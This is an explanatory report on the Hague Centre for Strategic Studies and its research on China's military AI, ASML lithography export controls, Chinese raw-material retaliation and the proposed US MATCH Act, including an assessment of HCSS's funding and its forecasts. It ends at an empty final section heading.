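# The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies on AI Geopolitics and Semiconductor Export Controls

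## What is HCSS, and why do Dutch chip machines matter to AI?

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) is a Dutch think tank that studies geopolitics, defence and security, largely on commission from governments. Its subjects include the contest between the United States and China over technology. The Netherlands matters in that contest because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, including the ones that train and run large AI models. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may sell a given machine to China, and HCSS is one of the organisations it asks for advice.

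Rob de Wijk, a professor and newspaper columnist, founded HCSS in 2007. It is still small, with over 25 researchers according to *Annual Report 2025* (Willemsen, 2025). In 2025 they produced more than 100 reports, briefs, articles and books, and commented in the media over 2,000 times. They work in five programmes: geopolitics and governance; economics and technology; defence and security; society and resilience; and climate, water and food.

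None of the five is solely responsible for China or chips. Much of the China work comes from Benedetta Girardi's group on Europe in the Indo-Pacific, which she coordinates. Hans Horan, who spent over seven years in the intelligence and security industry, covers the Indo-Pacific and cyber threats. Sofia Romansky writes on AI and China's armed forces. Irina Patrahau and Ron Stoop write on critical raw materials, the minerals such as gallium and germanium that chipmakers need and few countries supply. Joris Teer, who co-wrote several of the earlier studies on China and chips, left in April 2024.

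### Who pays for the research

On its funding page, HCSS lists contract research and research grants as its income, alongside projects it starts itself. The six members of its management team own all its shares. HCSS also states there that it has no link to a political party and answers to no outside corporate or national interest.

HCSS's *Client Overview 2025* (2026) groups clients by how much they paid. The top band, from €500,000 to €2 million, includes the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Ministry of Defence and the national police. The US Department of Defence and the Taipei Representative Office, Taiwan's de facto embassy, are among those that paid between €100,000 and €500,000. Microsoft paid between €50,000 and €100,000. The 2025 list has no chip companies, but HCSS's *Client Overview 2023* (2023) has one, the Dutch chipmaker NXP, in the €50,000 to €100,000 band.

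The US and Taiwanese governments both have an obvious stake in which chips China can make. The funding bands don't show what either government paid for in 2025, but the 2023 overview lists the American money under a Pentagon social science programme.

Two Dutch ministries buy much of their research through a framework contract, PROGRESS, which HCSS shares with Clingendael, another think tank in The Hague. In May 2023 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* questioned how transparent HCSS was about its clients, and members of parliament followed up. One asked whether HCSS had a framework contract worth €800,000 a year. The defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, answered "no" in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Futselaar (SP) aan de Ministers van Defensie* (2023), a record of written answers to the lower house. She explained that the contract was with Clingendael and that HCSS took part in it. She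 said each ministry spent €1 million a year on it, with about 60% going to Clingendael and 40% to HCSS. HCSS's share was therefore about €800,000 a year, the amount in the question.

The Ministry of Defence also orders studies outside that contract. Its list for 2020 to 2023, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FvD) aan de Minister van Defensie* (2023), includes work on submarines and air defence. The largest item was €427,000 for a platform on influencing behaviour in military settings. Judging by their titles, none of these studies was about chips or export controls. One Defence employee was on secondment at HCSS at the time.

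HCSS (2023) replied to the newspaper that the article contained untruths, that more than 95% of its research ends in a public report naming the client, and that it would start publishing a client list every year. Under HCSS's *Ethical Standards* (2023), HCSS alone decides on method and content, and a client can refuse publication but has no say in the findings. Romansky, Teer and Plantenga wrote their study of European AI research and China's military for the Ministry of Defence. Girardi and Horan (2026) wrote *Beyond Borders*, a study of Chinese interference in Dutch industry, under a programme that the Ministry of Foreign Affairs funds. Both reports carry a matching disclaimer that their authors alone are responsible for the content.

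So an HCSS recommendation is not Dutch policy. But clients can still shape the research without changing any findings, by choosing the questions and shelving unwelcome answers. If the 95% figure is right, little gets shelved, but that figure comes from HCSS itself. The minister who signs the Dutch export rules for chip machines works from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, one of HCSS's three biggest clients, so HCSS is assessing a client's work when it assesses those rules. Nothing in these documents suggests that this has biased a conclusion, but it is a good reason to check HCSS's forecasts against what happened afterwards.

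### From lithography machine to AI chip

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip. A manufacturer, most often TSMC in Taiwan, then builds it in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer, and other plants package and test it. For each layer, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the film. A chemical developer washes part of the film away, and etching cuts the pattern into the material underneath. The factory repeats these steps dozens of times for an advanced chip. Finer patterns fit more transistors on the chip and reduce the energy each one uses, which matters because AI needs enormous numbers of cheap, cool-running transistors.

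Very few companies can supply the machines. In *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, written in early 2023, Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, report that the Netherlands and Japan together held more than 99% of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019. American firms led in several other steps, such as etching and depositing material. Only ASML makes machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), the most advanced kind. Girardi and Horan name ASML's monopoly and TSMC's lead in manufacturing as perhaps the two most critical bottlenecks for China.

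This division of labour is why the United States needed the Dutch. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two if Dutch or Japanese companies helped.

The other two big Dutch chip companies are NXP and Nexperia. NXP supplies chips for cars, factories and secure connections. Nexperia makes MOSFETs, simple electronic switches used in almost everything with a plug or a battery. Neither company makes the processors that train AI models, so an argument about "Dutch chips" can easily confuse a monopoly on the machine needed to make frontier AI chips with a large share of the market for basic parts that car factories can't run without. China has leverage over both companies. It took 36% of NXP's exports in 2024, by Girardi and Horan's figures, and Nexperia belongs to the Chinese firm Wingtech, which is why the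 Dutch government intervened at the company in 2025.

### What the older machines can do

ASML also makes deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type. The best of these are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Most of the political argument is about them, and a short formula shows why:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from the middle of one line to the middle of the next in a repeating pattern, and the half-pitch is half of that, or roughly the width of a line. The wavelength is that of the light. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather; the water is what lifts it above 1 in an immersion machine. The last term, k₁, covers everything the factory can do to sharpen the image, through the mask, the lighting and the film. It cannot go below 0.25 in a single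 exposure, and 0.3 is a good working value. That gives:

- EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 12 nm
- Immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 43 nm

In one exposure, then, EUV can print lines about 25 nm apart, and immersion DUV lines about 86 nm apart.

"7 nm" is the name of a chip generation, and nothing on such a chip measures 7 nm. Its tightest wires are about 40 nm apart. EUV can print that spacing in a single exposure, while the smallest spacing immersion DUV can print in one exposure is twice as wide.

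But a factory can print every second line, etch those into the wafer, and then print the missing lines in the gaps. Two passes turn a spacing of 86 nm into 43 nm, and a slightly better k₁ of 0.28 brings it to 40 nm. Another method prints one set of lines, grows a thin wall on both sides of each line, and then removes the line, leaving two walls. Doing that twice divides the spacing by four, to about 21 nm, which is enough for the finest parts of a 7 nm transistor. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 with immersion machines alone, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has since made 7 nm-class chips without EUV.

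Each extra pass adds steps and time, and has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres, or the chip is scrap. CSIS concluded that a factory using only old equipment would find it extremely difficult to make advanced chips in competitive quantity and quality and at a competitive price. That argument is sound for a company that has to make a profit, but weaker for China, because a government that badly wants AI chips can tolerate a lot of scrap. CSIS partly concedes this when it describes how massive subsidies free Chinese chipmakers from commercial pressure.

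American calls to restrict immersion DUV machines predate the Dutch rules. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended that the Netherlands and Japan refuse by default to export EUV and immersion DUV machines to China. The commission considered chips at 16 nm and below to be the most useful for advanced AI. It wanted to slow large-scale Chinese production of 7 nm and 5 nm chips, partly by making it harder for Chinese factories to repair or replace the machines they already had.

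### The Dutch controls, 2019 to 2025

The Dutch government restricted EUV machines first. According to CSIS, it stopped granting licences to export them to China in 2019, and ASML has never delivered one there. The government could withhold licences without a new law because EUV machines were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their rules for dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). Such a decision need not appear in an official journal, so this report relies on CSIS for the date.

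Immersion DUV was not on the Wassenaar list because of how the list applies the formula. The list covers machines that use light shorter than 193 nm or can print features of 45 nm or less. It sets k₁ at 0.35, which puts an immersion machine at 50 nm, and it does not count printing in several passes. With k₁ at 0.3, the same machine would fall just inside the limit, at 43 nm. Changing the list requires every member to agree, and Russia is a member, so any control on these machines had to come from outside Wassenaar.

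In late January 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal that some officials preferred to call an "understanding". The three governments kept the terms secret. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the deal covered advanced lithography, and CSIS inferred from the American rules of October 2022 that the restrictions probably started at immersion DUV machines.

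That inference was correct. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced a national licence rule to parliament on 8 March 2023. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) confirms that the rule was published on 30 June and would apply from 1 September 2023, on grounds of national security. It covered ASML's newer immersion models, from the 2000i upwards. CSIS was wrong about the legal route, however. It had pointed to an article of EU law on weapons of mass destruction and missiles, but the government cited two others in its explanation to the Tweede Kamer, under which a member state reports its national controls to Brussels and other member states may copy them.

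The rule requires a licence but does not itself ban sales. Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to Introduce Supplemental Export Controls for Advanced Semiconductor Production Equipment* (2023) notes that it covers exports to any country outside the EU, so the text does not single out China. Under the rule as printed in the government gazette, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), the minister has considerable discretion to attach conditions to a licence, or to withdraw one later if foreign or security policy calls for it.

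A year later, the Dutch government extended its export controls to two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i. Schreinemacher's successor, Reinette Klever, announced the change on 6 September 2024, and it took effect the next day, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). The first rule, by contrast, had given ASML's customers months to prepare.

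The next extension covered certain measuring and inspection equipment. A factory that prints each layer in several passes depends on this equipment to check whether the passes line up. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) appeared on 15 January 2025 and took effect on 1 April, leaving existing licences under the old terms. The government amended the rule again in November 2025, and the proposed US MATCH Act has since reopened the argument over the older machines.

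## What does HCSS say about China's AI ambitions and Europe's part in them?

HCSS makes its case in *Protecting European AI-Related Innovations*, which Romansky, Teer and Plantenga wrote with Datenna, a company that collects public data on Chinese firms and institutes. Datenna (2025) announced the study in February 2025, but the authors had stopped taking in new evidence on 14 April 2024. The argument runs roughly as follows:

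1. China wants to lead the world in AI and to stop relying on foreigners for it.
2. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the work of Chinese companies and universities also serves the armed forces.
3. If the military balance in the Indo-Pacific tipped towards China, Europe would suffer, because it relies on American protection and on East Asian factories.
4. Europe should therefore keep certain technologies and know-how out of Chinese hands.

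Few people dispute China's AI ambitions, since its government has published them, but it is less obvious what China wants AI for. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than pursue artificial general intelligence, and that they want to develop every part of the technology at home, from chips to applications. This still worries HCSS, because ordinary AI can be very useful to an army.

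HCSS and Datenna thought that policymakers knew too little about which technologies China's military AI depends on and who in China makes them. HCSS did a qualitative study of the technologies, while Datenna analysed its records on more than 45 million Chinese entities. Datenna flags an entity as possibly linked to defence for several reasons, such as taking part in military procurement or holding patents in defence or dual-use technology. Users can then trace the entity's owners and managers, which is a good way to find out who a European university is really dealing with. However, this can't show that a particular piece of European research ended up in a Chinese weapon.

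In 2021, HCSS asked experts which emerging technologies would matter most in future wars. They chose AI, big data, photonics, quantum technology, robotics and autonomous systems, and semiconductor lithography. *China's military rise and European technology* (Teer, 2022) explains the appeal of AI through the "kill chain", the time between spotting a target and destroying it. Computers that sift data from satellites, ships and aircraft can shorten that time, and may one day direct swarms of drones.

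### How much civilian AI reaches the Chinese army?

Xi Jinping launched military-civil fusion as a campaign, calling on commercial companies to help build up the defence industry. *Open by Design, Exposed by Default*, a paper from the Stockholm think tank ISDP, says the policy creates legal routes for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to obtain civilian technology and information, but that nothing is transferred automatically. This is more careful than a literal reading of the policy, which would make every Chinese AI laboratory a military one. The PLA's purchases are the best evidence of how much it obtains.

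Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024), a separate brief, found 1,617 procurement announcements since 2020 with the Chinese words for "smart" or "intelligence" in the headline. It sorted them into four themes: securing infrastructure, gathering information, training, and combat systems. The total probably overstates how much AI the PLA is buying, because those words in a headline don't necessarily mean the purchase involves AI, and the infrastructure theme includes "smart" buildings and controlled access to equipment. Other purchases are plainly military, such as drone clusters, software that recognises several targets at once, and AI to help commanders make decisions.

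In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a stricter measure. It collected 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024 of AI-related contracts that the PLA had actually awarded. CSET counted 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract, but only 338 that won two or more. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties were still the leading contractors.

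Nearly four in five suppliers appear only once in these records. Military-civil fusion is real in that many organisations sell AI to the army, but most are not regular suppliers. If a European partner's name appears in the records, it matters a lot whether it appears once or eighty times.

The PLA has since taken up civilian AI models too. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of a November 2026 report by two US House committees, reports that the PLA used models including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training, sought servers to run them for a command system, and explored using Chinese models to write software on isolated networks. The chairmen of both committees are not neutral, since they want to keep Chinese models out of American federal contracts, but the procurement records they cite are consistent with the pattern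 that Datenna and CSET found.

Military-civil fusion may have had little to do with it. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of many of their models, so anyone, including the Chinese army or any other army, can download and run them without a special policy.

### How does European knowledge get to China?

In 2022, Teer described the main routes by which European knowledge reaches China, drawing partly on earlier research by Datenna. Chinese companies buy European ones or set up joint ventures with them, and Chinese and European universities do research together. Doctoral students also come to Europe from institutions tied to the PLA, and some knowledge is stolen.

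He gives three examples of European companies that Chinese firms bought or partnered with. In 2016 the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China and other investors bought 95% of Aritex, a Spanish supplier to Boeing and Airbus, and Chinese staff then took over the board. A year later the state-backed Tus Holdings bought two-thirds of Stjernberg Automation, a Swedish laser technology specialist, which then set up two ventures in China. The French company Safran makes aircraft wiring in a joint venture with a Chinese manufacturer that also builds and repairs planes for China's air force and navy.

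A student publication found that Delft University of Technology was working with four of the seven leading Chinese universities that support military technology. Dutch military intelligence had warned of some 80 Chinese doctoral students in the Netherlands with direct links to the defence sector or the PLA. HCSS's *Europese universiteiten helpen China om 's werelds modernste leger op te bouwen* (2022) reports that journalists from Follow the Money and ten other media outlets found almost 300 militarily sensitive studies in the Netherlands alone, on subjects ranging from drones and AI to shipping and underwater communication.

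Two of Datenna's examples from 2024 are more troubling, because these partners looked respectable:

- **Xi'an Jiaotong University** won 82 of the 114 military tenders it had bid for since 2020. No government had put it on a blacklist. It also founded an alliance that had grown to at least 151 universities in 38 countries and regions.
- **The Institute of Atmospheric Physics** in Beijing won 12 of 19, mostly for the PLA's Strategic Support Force. It builds weather models for the military and works with institutes in Germany, France, Britain, Norway and Belgium, among others.

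These cases show that Europeans work with suppliers of the Chinese army, often with no rule against it, but not how much the army gained. A better weather model helps farmers as well as the navy, and nobody has measured how much the European partners contributed to the institute's military work. The company cases involve aircraft and lasers, so they show that technology can reach the army this way, but not that much AI has done so.

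Teer cites Abdul Qadir Khan as a historical warning. Khan stole Dutch ultracentrifuge technology for Pakistan's atomic bomb and later sold it to North Korea and Iran. His employer and the Dutch security service had dismissed a colleague's suspicions. The case is a strong example of official complacency but a less helpful guide to AI, because centrifuge designs were secret and AI researchers publish most of what they find. Chinese engineers could still read published papers if a joint project were stopped, but they could lose access to training, equipment, unpublished data and the experience of people who have done the work before.

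### Would a stronger Chinese army hurt Europe?

There are no data on what a war over Taiwan would do to Europe, so HCSS has to rely on judgement. *The Consequences and Implications for European Security and Policy* (Teer, Sweijs and Thompson, 2021) considers a war between China and the United States in the seas near China, as well as China's growing reach in distant waters and its command of critical resources. Clingendael's *China's 'World-Class Military' in the Indo-Pacific* (2026) comes to a similar view, and all three of its scenarios for 2049 have major consequences for European security.

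It seems right that a Chinese victory over Taiwan would be very bad for Europe, which buys so much from East Asia, but it is less clear that European AI would contribute much to one. In 2022 Teer thought the PLA's most serious gaps were in fighter jets, anti-submarine warfare and aircraft carriers. He compared the PLA to a three-wheeled car on which China had already spent 90% of the money. AI might help somewhat with hunting submarines, but European jet engine technology looks more likely to help fill these gaps than a European machine-learning paper. Teer would reply that China is also preparing for a different kind of war, in which sensors, software and drones count for more. That's plausible, and procurement records suggest that the PLA believes it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024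 that bear on its priorities for AI in command, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. These requests are evidence of what the PLA wants, but they provide little evidence of whether it needs Europe to get it.

### What should Europe restrict?

Romansky and colleagues aimed their recommendations at European policymakers who write the rules on technology transfer. Teer had proposed three steps for the Netherlands in 2022. Companies and universities would have to notify the government of collaborations with China in "high-risk fields". The government would define those fields by the technologies and types of weapon that would make a rival like the PLA much more powerful. A specialised body would be able to block university projects, takeovers and joint ventures. Teer thought the National Security Council that the Dutch government had promised might suit this role.

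The main difficulty is the definition. Jan Paternotte, then the parliamentary leader of the governing party D66, said at a round table that AI, semiconductors and robotics made up over half of the Netherlands' knowledge collaborations with China. A list of whole fields would therefore cover most of the cooperation, including much harmless work. Teer's approach of starting from the weapons is better, though an official would still have to guess what a general-purpose algorithm might be used for. The duty to notify looks like the strongest of the three, because it would be a small burden and would produce data that everyone in this debate lacks.

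Researchers at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin made the opposing case. MERICS (2023) counted nearly 37,000 AI-relevant papers written jointly by researchers in China and Europe between 2017 and 2022, about 7% of China's English-language output in the field. Of the top AI doctoral students in Germany, 7% had taken their first degree in China. MERICS concluded that broadly severing AI ties was "not realistic" and wanted governments to make safe collaboration possible. Europe also benefits from these ties. MERICS noted that several European companies run AI laboratories in China and that corporate partnerships work on uses such as drug discovery.

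This is a good argument against cutting Europe off from Chinese AI research, but HCSS only wants to restrict selected transfers. MERICS wants a more systematic approach to collaboration, and CSET wants to impede the PLA while letting benign work continue. All three could probably agree to reject a drone project with a university that has won 82 military tenders, and to allow a cancer study with a hospital that has won none. Cases in between, like the weather institute, are harder, and general appeals to openness or security don't do much to settle them.

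### Does Europe's contribution still matter in 2026?

China needs European ideas less than it did when the study ended. In 2024 it overtook the United States in spending on research and development, according to MERICS. Bruegel's *What can Europe learn from China's critical-tech innovation push?* (2025) finds that the United States leads overall in AI, chips and quantum computing, while China is closing the gap and Europe is struggling with fragmented research. HCSS has noticed the same weakness in Europe. Romansky and colleagues have since examined Europe's progress on AI in a series on Mario Draghi's warnings that the EU was falling behind.

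In June 2026, a Chinese team drafted a list of technologies in 63 sectors that China could deny to the United States and its allies, according to The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026). The list included small AI computers that run outside data centres. A draft by researchers isn't government policy, but it suggests that China is no longer mainly a borrower of technology.

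China has added far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in its collection of analyses *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. In November 2026, Ben Cottier of Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, which would give Colossus 2 the equivalent of well over a million.

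Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. For 2028, Epoch projects that Nvidia will have 11 times as much high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to receive data quickly, and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these advantages give Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's output.

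Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the country's total and eight times the capacity of Horinger. Datenna also found no significant drop in AI chip purchases by PLA-linked bodies after the American controls of 2022, but it relied on procurement notices, and a single notice may cover a handful of chips or thousands.

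How much the chip shortage hurts the PLA depends on what the PLA wants to do with AI. Training a model that can compete with the best American ones takes an enormous number of chips. Running a finished model on an isolated network takes far fewer, and China can surely spare those for its army. The shortage therefore holds back Chinese AI companies more than it does a military cyber unit running a downloaded model such as Qwen.

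For European policy, this makes controls on hardware more important relative to controls on research. Blocking a joint AI paper probably denies China much less now than it would have in 2017. But Huawei's chips are still at the 5 to 7 nm generations, and Epoch identifies export controls as the constraint on the company's most important ways of improving them. Huawei would need ASML's EUV machines to get past that point.

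## What has HCSS said about restricting ASML's exports, and were its forecasts right?

When the Netherlands stops ASML from selling a machine to China, China might restrict its own exports in return. HCSS studied this risk in *Reaching breaking point* (Teer and Bertolini, 2022), before the Dutch government had restricted any immersion machines. The paper described a fragile balance in which the United States and its allies dominate chipmaking, while China and Russia dominate the supply of many raw materials that chipmakers need. Pressure from one side gives the other a reason to use its own advantage.

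The title refers to the point at which tension between two countries becomes so severe that they stop selling each other vital goods. Europe and Russia had just reached it. Their gas trade continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, but after the full invasion of Ukraine Russia cut deliveries to a quarter of their 2019 level. It also stopped exporting neon, which chipmakers use in lasers. Teer and Bertolini thought Europe's relations with China were on a similar path, but at an earlier stage. China produced 97% of the world's gallium in 2020, 68% of its germanium and 58% of its rare earths. Europe couldn't replace these supplies quickly, because a new mine takes seven to 20 years to go from early exploration to full production.

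### What did the 49 experts expect?

In *Threats to the supply of critical raw materials for semiconductors*, Teer and Bertolini (2022) listed ten threats. They derived eight from the break with Russia, which had involved an embargo, a war and sanctions, and the other two from data on prices and demand. In May and June 2022, 49 experts scored each threat from 0 to 10 for its probability within five and ten years, and for its impact on Europe's supply of chips and finished products. HCSS then multiplied average probability by average impact. The table shows the paper's raw scores, ordered by the ten-year result.

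| Threat | Impact | Probability, 5 years | Probability, 10 years | Product, 5 years | Product, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage caused by rising demand | 7.6 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 52.7 | 58.0 |
| Chinese embargo on gallium, germanium, cobalt and rare earths | 7.9 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 36.7 | 47.5 |
| Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan | 8.3 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 36.0 | 47.1 |
| Instability in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 38.4 | 43.2 |
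| Russian embargo on palladium | 7.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 38.8 | 40.1 |
| Strict Western environmental and social rules | 7.0 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 36.1 | 39.0 |
| Events inside China, such as lockdowns | 6.7 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 37.4 | 36.3 |
| War in the South China Sea | 8.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 27.6 | 36.1 |
| War in the East China Sea | 8.3 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 26.7 | 35.3 |
| US blockade of China's oil and gas imports | 7.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 24.4 | 28.4 |

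A Chinese embargo ranked fifth for likelihood over five years and second over ten. The five-year ranking means little, because second and seventh place are less than three points apart. Over ten years, the experts thought an embargo was more likely than not, and only a shortage caused by rising demand scored clearly higher.

There are reasons to doubt the exact averages. The average probability of disruptive events inside China falls from 5.5 within five years to 5.4 within ten. That is impossible if everyone understood the question, since anything that happens within five years also happens within ten. The experts were also not very independent of HCSS. Of the 29 who agreed to be named, seven worked for or with HCSS and three worked for the two ministries that funded the study. Their views also differed by specialism. Economic security experts gave a Chinese embargo the highest impact of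 all ten threats, while East Asia experts were less concerned about it and thought an attack on Taiwan less likely than the whole group did.

### What did HCSS advise?

In the report, HCSS advised the Dutch government to put security of supply first, test the economy against severe shortages, and invest in mines abroad, above all in Canada and Australia. It also expected Europe's dependence on Washington to push the EU further into the technology contest on the American side. It therefore advised the Netherlands and its chip companies to look for ways to get more in return for taking part.

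A shorter version went to parliament on 14 October 2022, a week after the United States announced sweeping controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China. In this position paper, Teer and Bertolini (2022), in *Chips, kritieke grondstoffen en Nederlands-Europese economische veiligheid*, wrote that neither the Netherlands nor the EU had the power to reverse the turn from cheap supply to secure supply. They saw a good chance that China would answer the American measures, possibly by withholding raw materials, although until then it had mostly stuck to angry words. They gave parliament three pieces of advice:

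1. Plan for the worst case. The EU still got almost 40% of its gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine, after 15 years of worsening relations.
2. Over the next five years, strengthen Europe's place in chipmaking, to keep leverage over China, Russia and also the United States. One of the proposals was to build a lot of houses around Eindhoven, the region where ASML is based.
3. Reduce dependence on Chinese and Russian raw materials, which would take about ten years to produce real results.

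The housing proposal is among the paper's more practical ideas. ASML can't grow near Eindhoven if its engineers have nowhere to live, and the Dutch government can help with housing without US or Chinese approval.

Neither the position paper nor the report's summary of its recommendations says whether the government should let ASML sell immersion machines to China. Both take American pressure as given and focus on preparing for its consequences. Teer's comments to the BBC about ASML were also descriptive. In HCSS's account of the interview, he said the Americans were "almost all-in" on holding China back. He recalled that the Chinese ambassador had warned the Dutch not to give in to American pressure over EUV, and that two days later the American ambassador said such technology did not belong in certain places.

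### Did China retaliate?

In March 2023, days after the Dutch government announced its first controls on immersion machines, Teer told the Dutch news agency ANP to expect Chinese countermeasures. HCSS's *rekening houden met tegenmaatregelen China over chips* (2023) records his view that the Netherlands had so far got off lightly, perhaps because it had so much technology to offer. He named gallium, rare earths and cobalt as materials China could use to apply pressure. Maaike Okano-Heijmans of Clingendael, interviewed alongside him, said a response could come the next day or in six months. She thought a very harsh response against the Netherlands was less likely because China's main quarrel was with the United States.

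The Dutch government published its export rule on 30 June, and on 3 July China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need a licence from 1 August. Teer and Bertolini had named both metals as possible targets the year before. The forecast was good but not very bold, since China had already restricted rare-earth supplies in 2010.

The 49 experts did less well, because they underestimated how soon China would act and overestimated the damage its first move would do. On average they rated the likelihood of an embargo within five years at 4.6 out of ten, or slightly less likely than not, and China imposed restrictions barely a year after the survey closed. The restrictions were a licence requirement, which is milder than the embargo the experts had in mind. Teer said the consequences would be far-reaching if China really stopped granting licences. It did not stop altogether,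 and Europe's chip supply did not suffer the severe disruption that the survey associated with an embargo.

The three-day gap between the Dutch rule and China's curbs suggests that China was responding to the Dutch, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* drew the same link. In HCSS's *China slaat terug* (2023), Teer more cautiously calls the curbs a reaction to American-led efforts to stop China from making advanced chips, with the ASML restrictions probably the final trigger. His account seems about right, because the Dutch rule itself came out of a deal with Washington, which makes the two causes hard to separate. China also applied its licences to buyers everywhere. To punish only the Dutch, it could have held up their goods at customs, as Okano-Heijmans had suggested it might.

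China's later export controls seem more clearly aimed at Washington. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls again, China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States specifically. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs on China, it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths. The tariffs explain that timing far better than a Dutch rule on measuring equipment, which took effect on 1 April but had been published in January. China announced much broader rare-earth rules that October, then suspended them in November under a truce with Trump. Since China bargained over the rules with Washington, Washington was presumably the target, though European factories also needed licences.

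China's clearest retaliation against the Netherlands was over Nexperia, not ASML. After the Dutch government intervened at Nexperia in 2025, China blocked exports of the company's chips. Carmakers around the world ran short within weeks, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*. HCSS had been right to worry about bottlenecks, but it had looked mainly at minerals, and this shortage was of a cheap finished part.

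Teer and Bertolini also predicted that Europe's efforts to find new suppliers would come too late. *Starting with the end in mind* (Teer and Seaman, 2025), which followed a workshop with 33 participants from governments, industry and research, gives this some support. It found that the EU's approach to critical raw materials was not producing results fast enough. Teer had by then moved to the EU Institute for Security Studies, so this isn't an HCSS finding. It also isn't fully independent, because he was in effect assessing his own forecast.

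### What would the MATCH Act do?

The pressure on ASML in 2026 comes from the US Congress. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House on 2 April, and a Senate version followed on 13 April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the original bill would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted. Allies would get 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. If they did not, the United States would use its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

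Baumgartner then offered a longer text for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's session on 22 April, when the committee advanced the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) sets out a slower procedure:

1. Within 90 days, US agencies identify the "key chokepoint" machines and the factories in China and other rival states that make advanced chips.
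2. American diplomats ask allies to control those machines for the whole country, refuse by default to supply the listed factories, and require a licence for servicing equipment there.
3. After 240 days, the agencies either certify that every allied supplier has complied or name those that have not. The commerce secretary can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days.
4. The United States imposes its own controls on machines from the countries it has named.

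The difference between the deadlines matters in The Hague. If Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026, a 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and a 240-day deadline on 28 August, or 27 October with the full extension. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report of 5 December, still gives 150 days.

The amendment claims jurisdiction over a foreign machine if it is made directly with American technology, contains even one controlled American part, or contains chips presumed to have been made with American software or equipment. Almost every modern machine contains such chips, so it's hard to see how ASML could avoid coverage by redesigning its machines. The United States could also restrict the use of essential American components in the machines.

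An ally that complied could get the American controls lifted, but the United States would have to reimpose them within 60 days of deciding that the ally had materially weakened its rules, including by how it issued licences. The Dutch rules of 2023 give the trade minister wide discretion over licences. The minister would formally keep that discretion, but the United States would check how it was used.

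### Are tighter controls on ASML a good idea?

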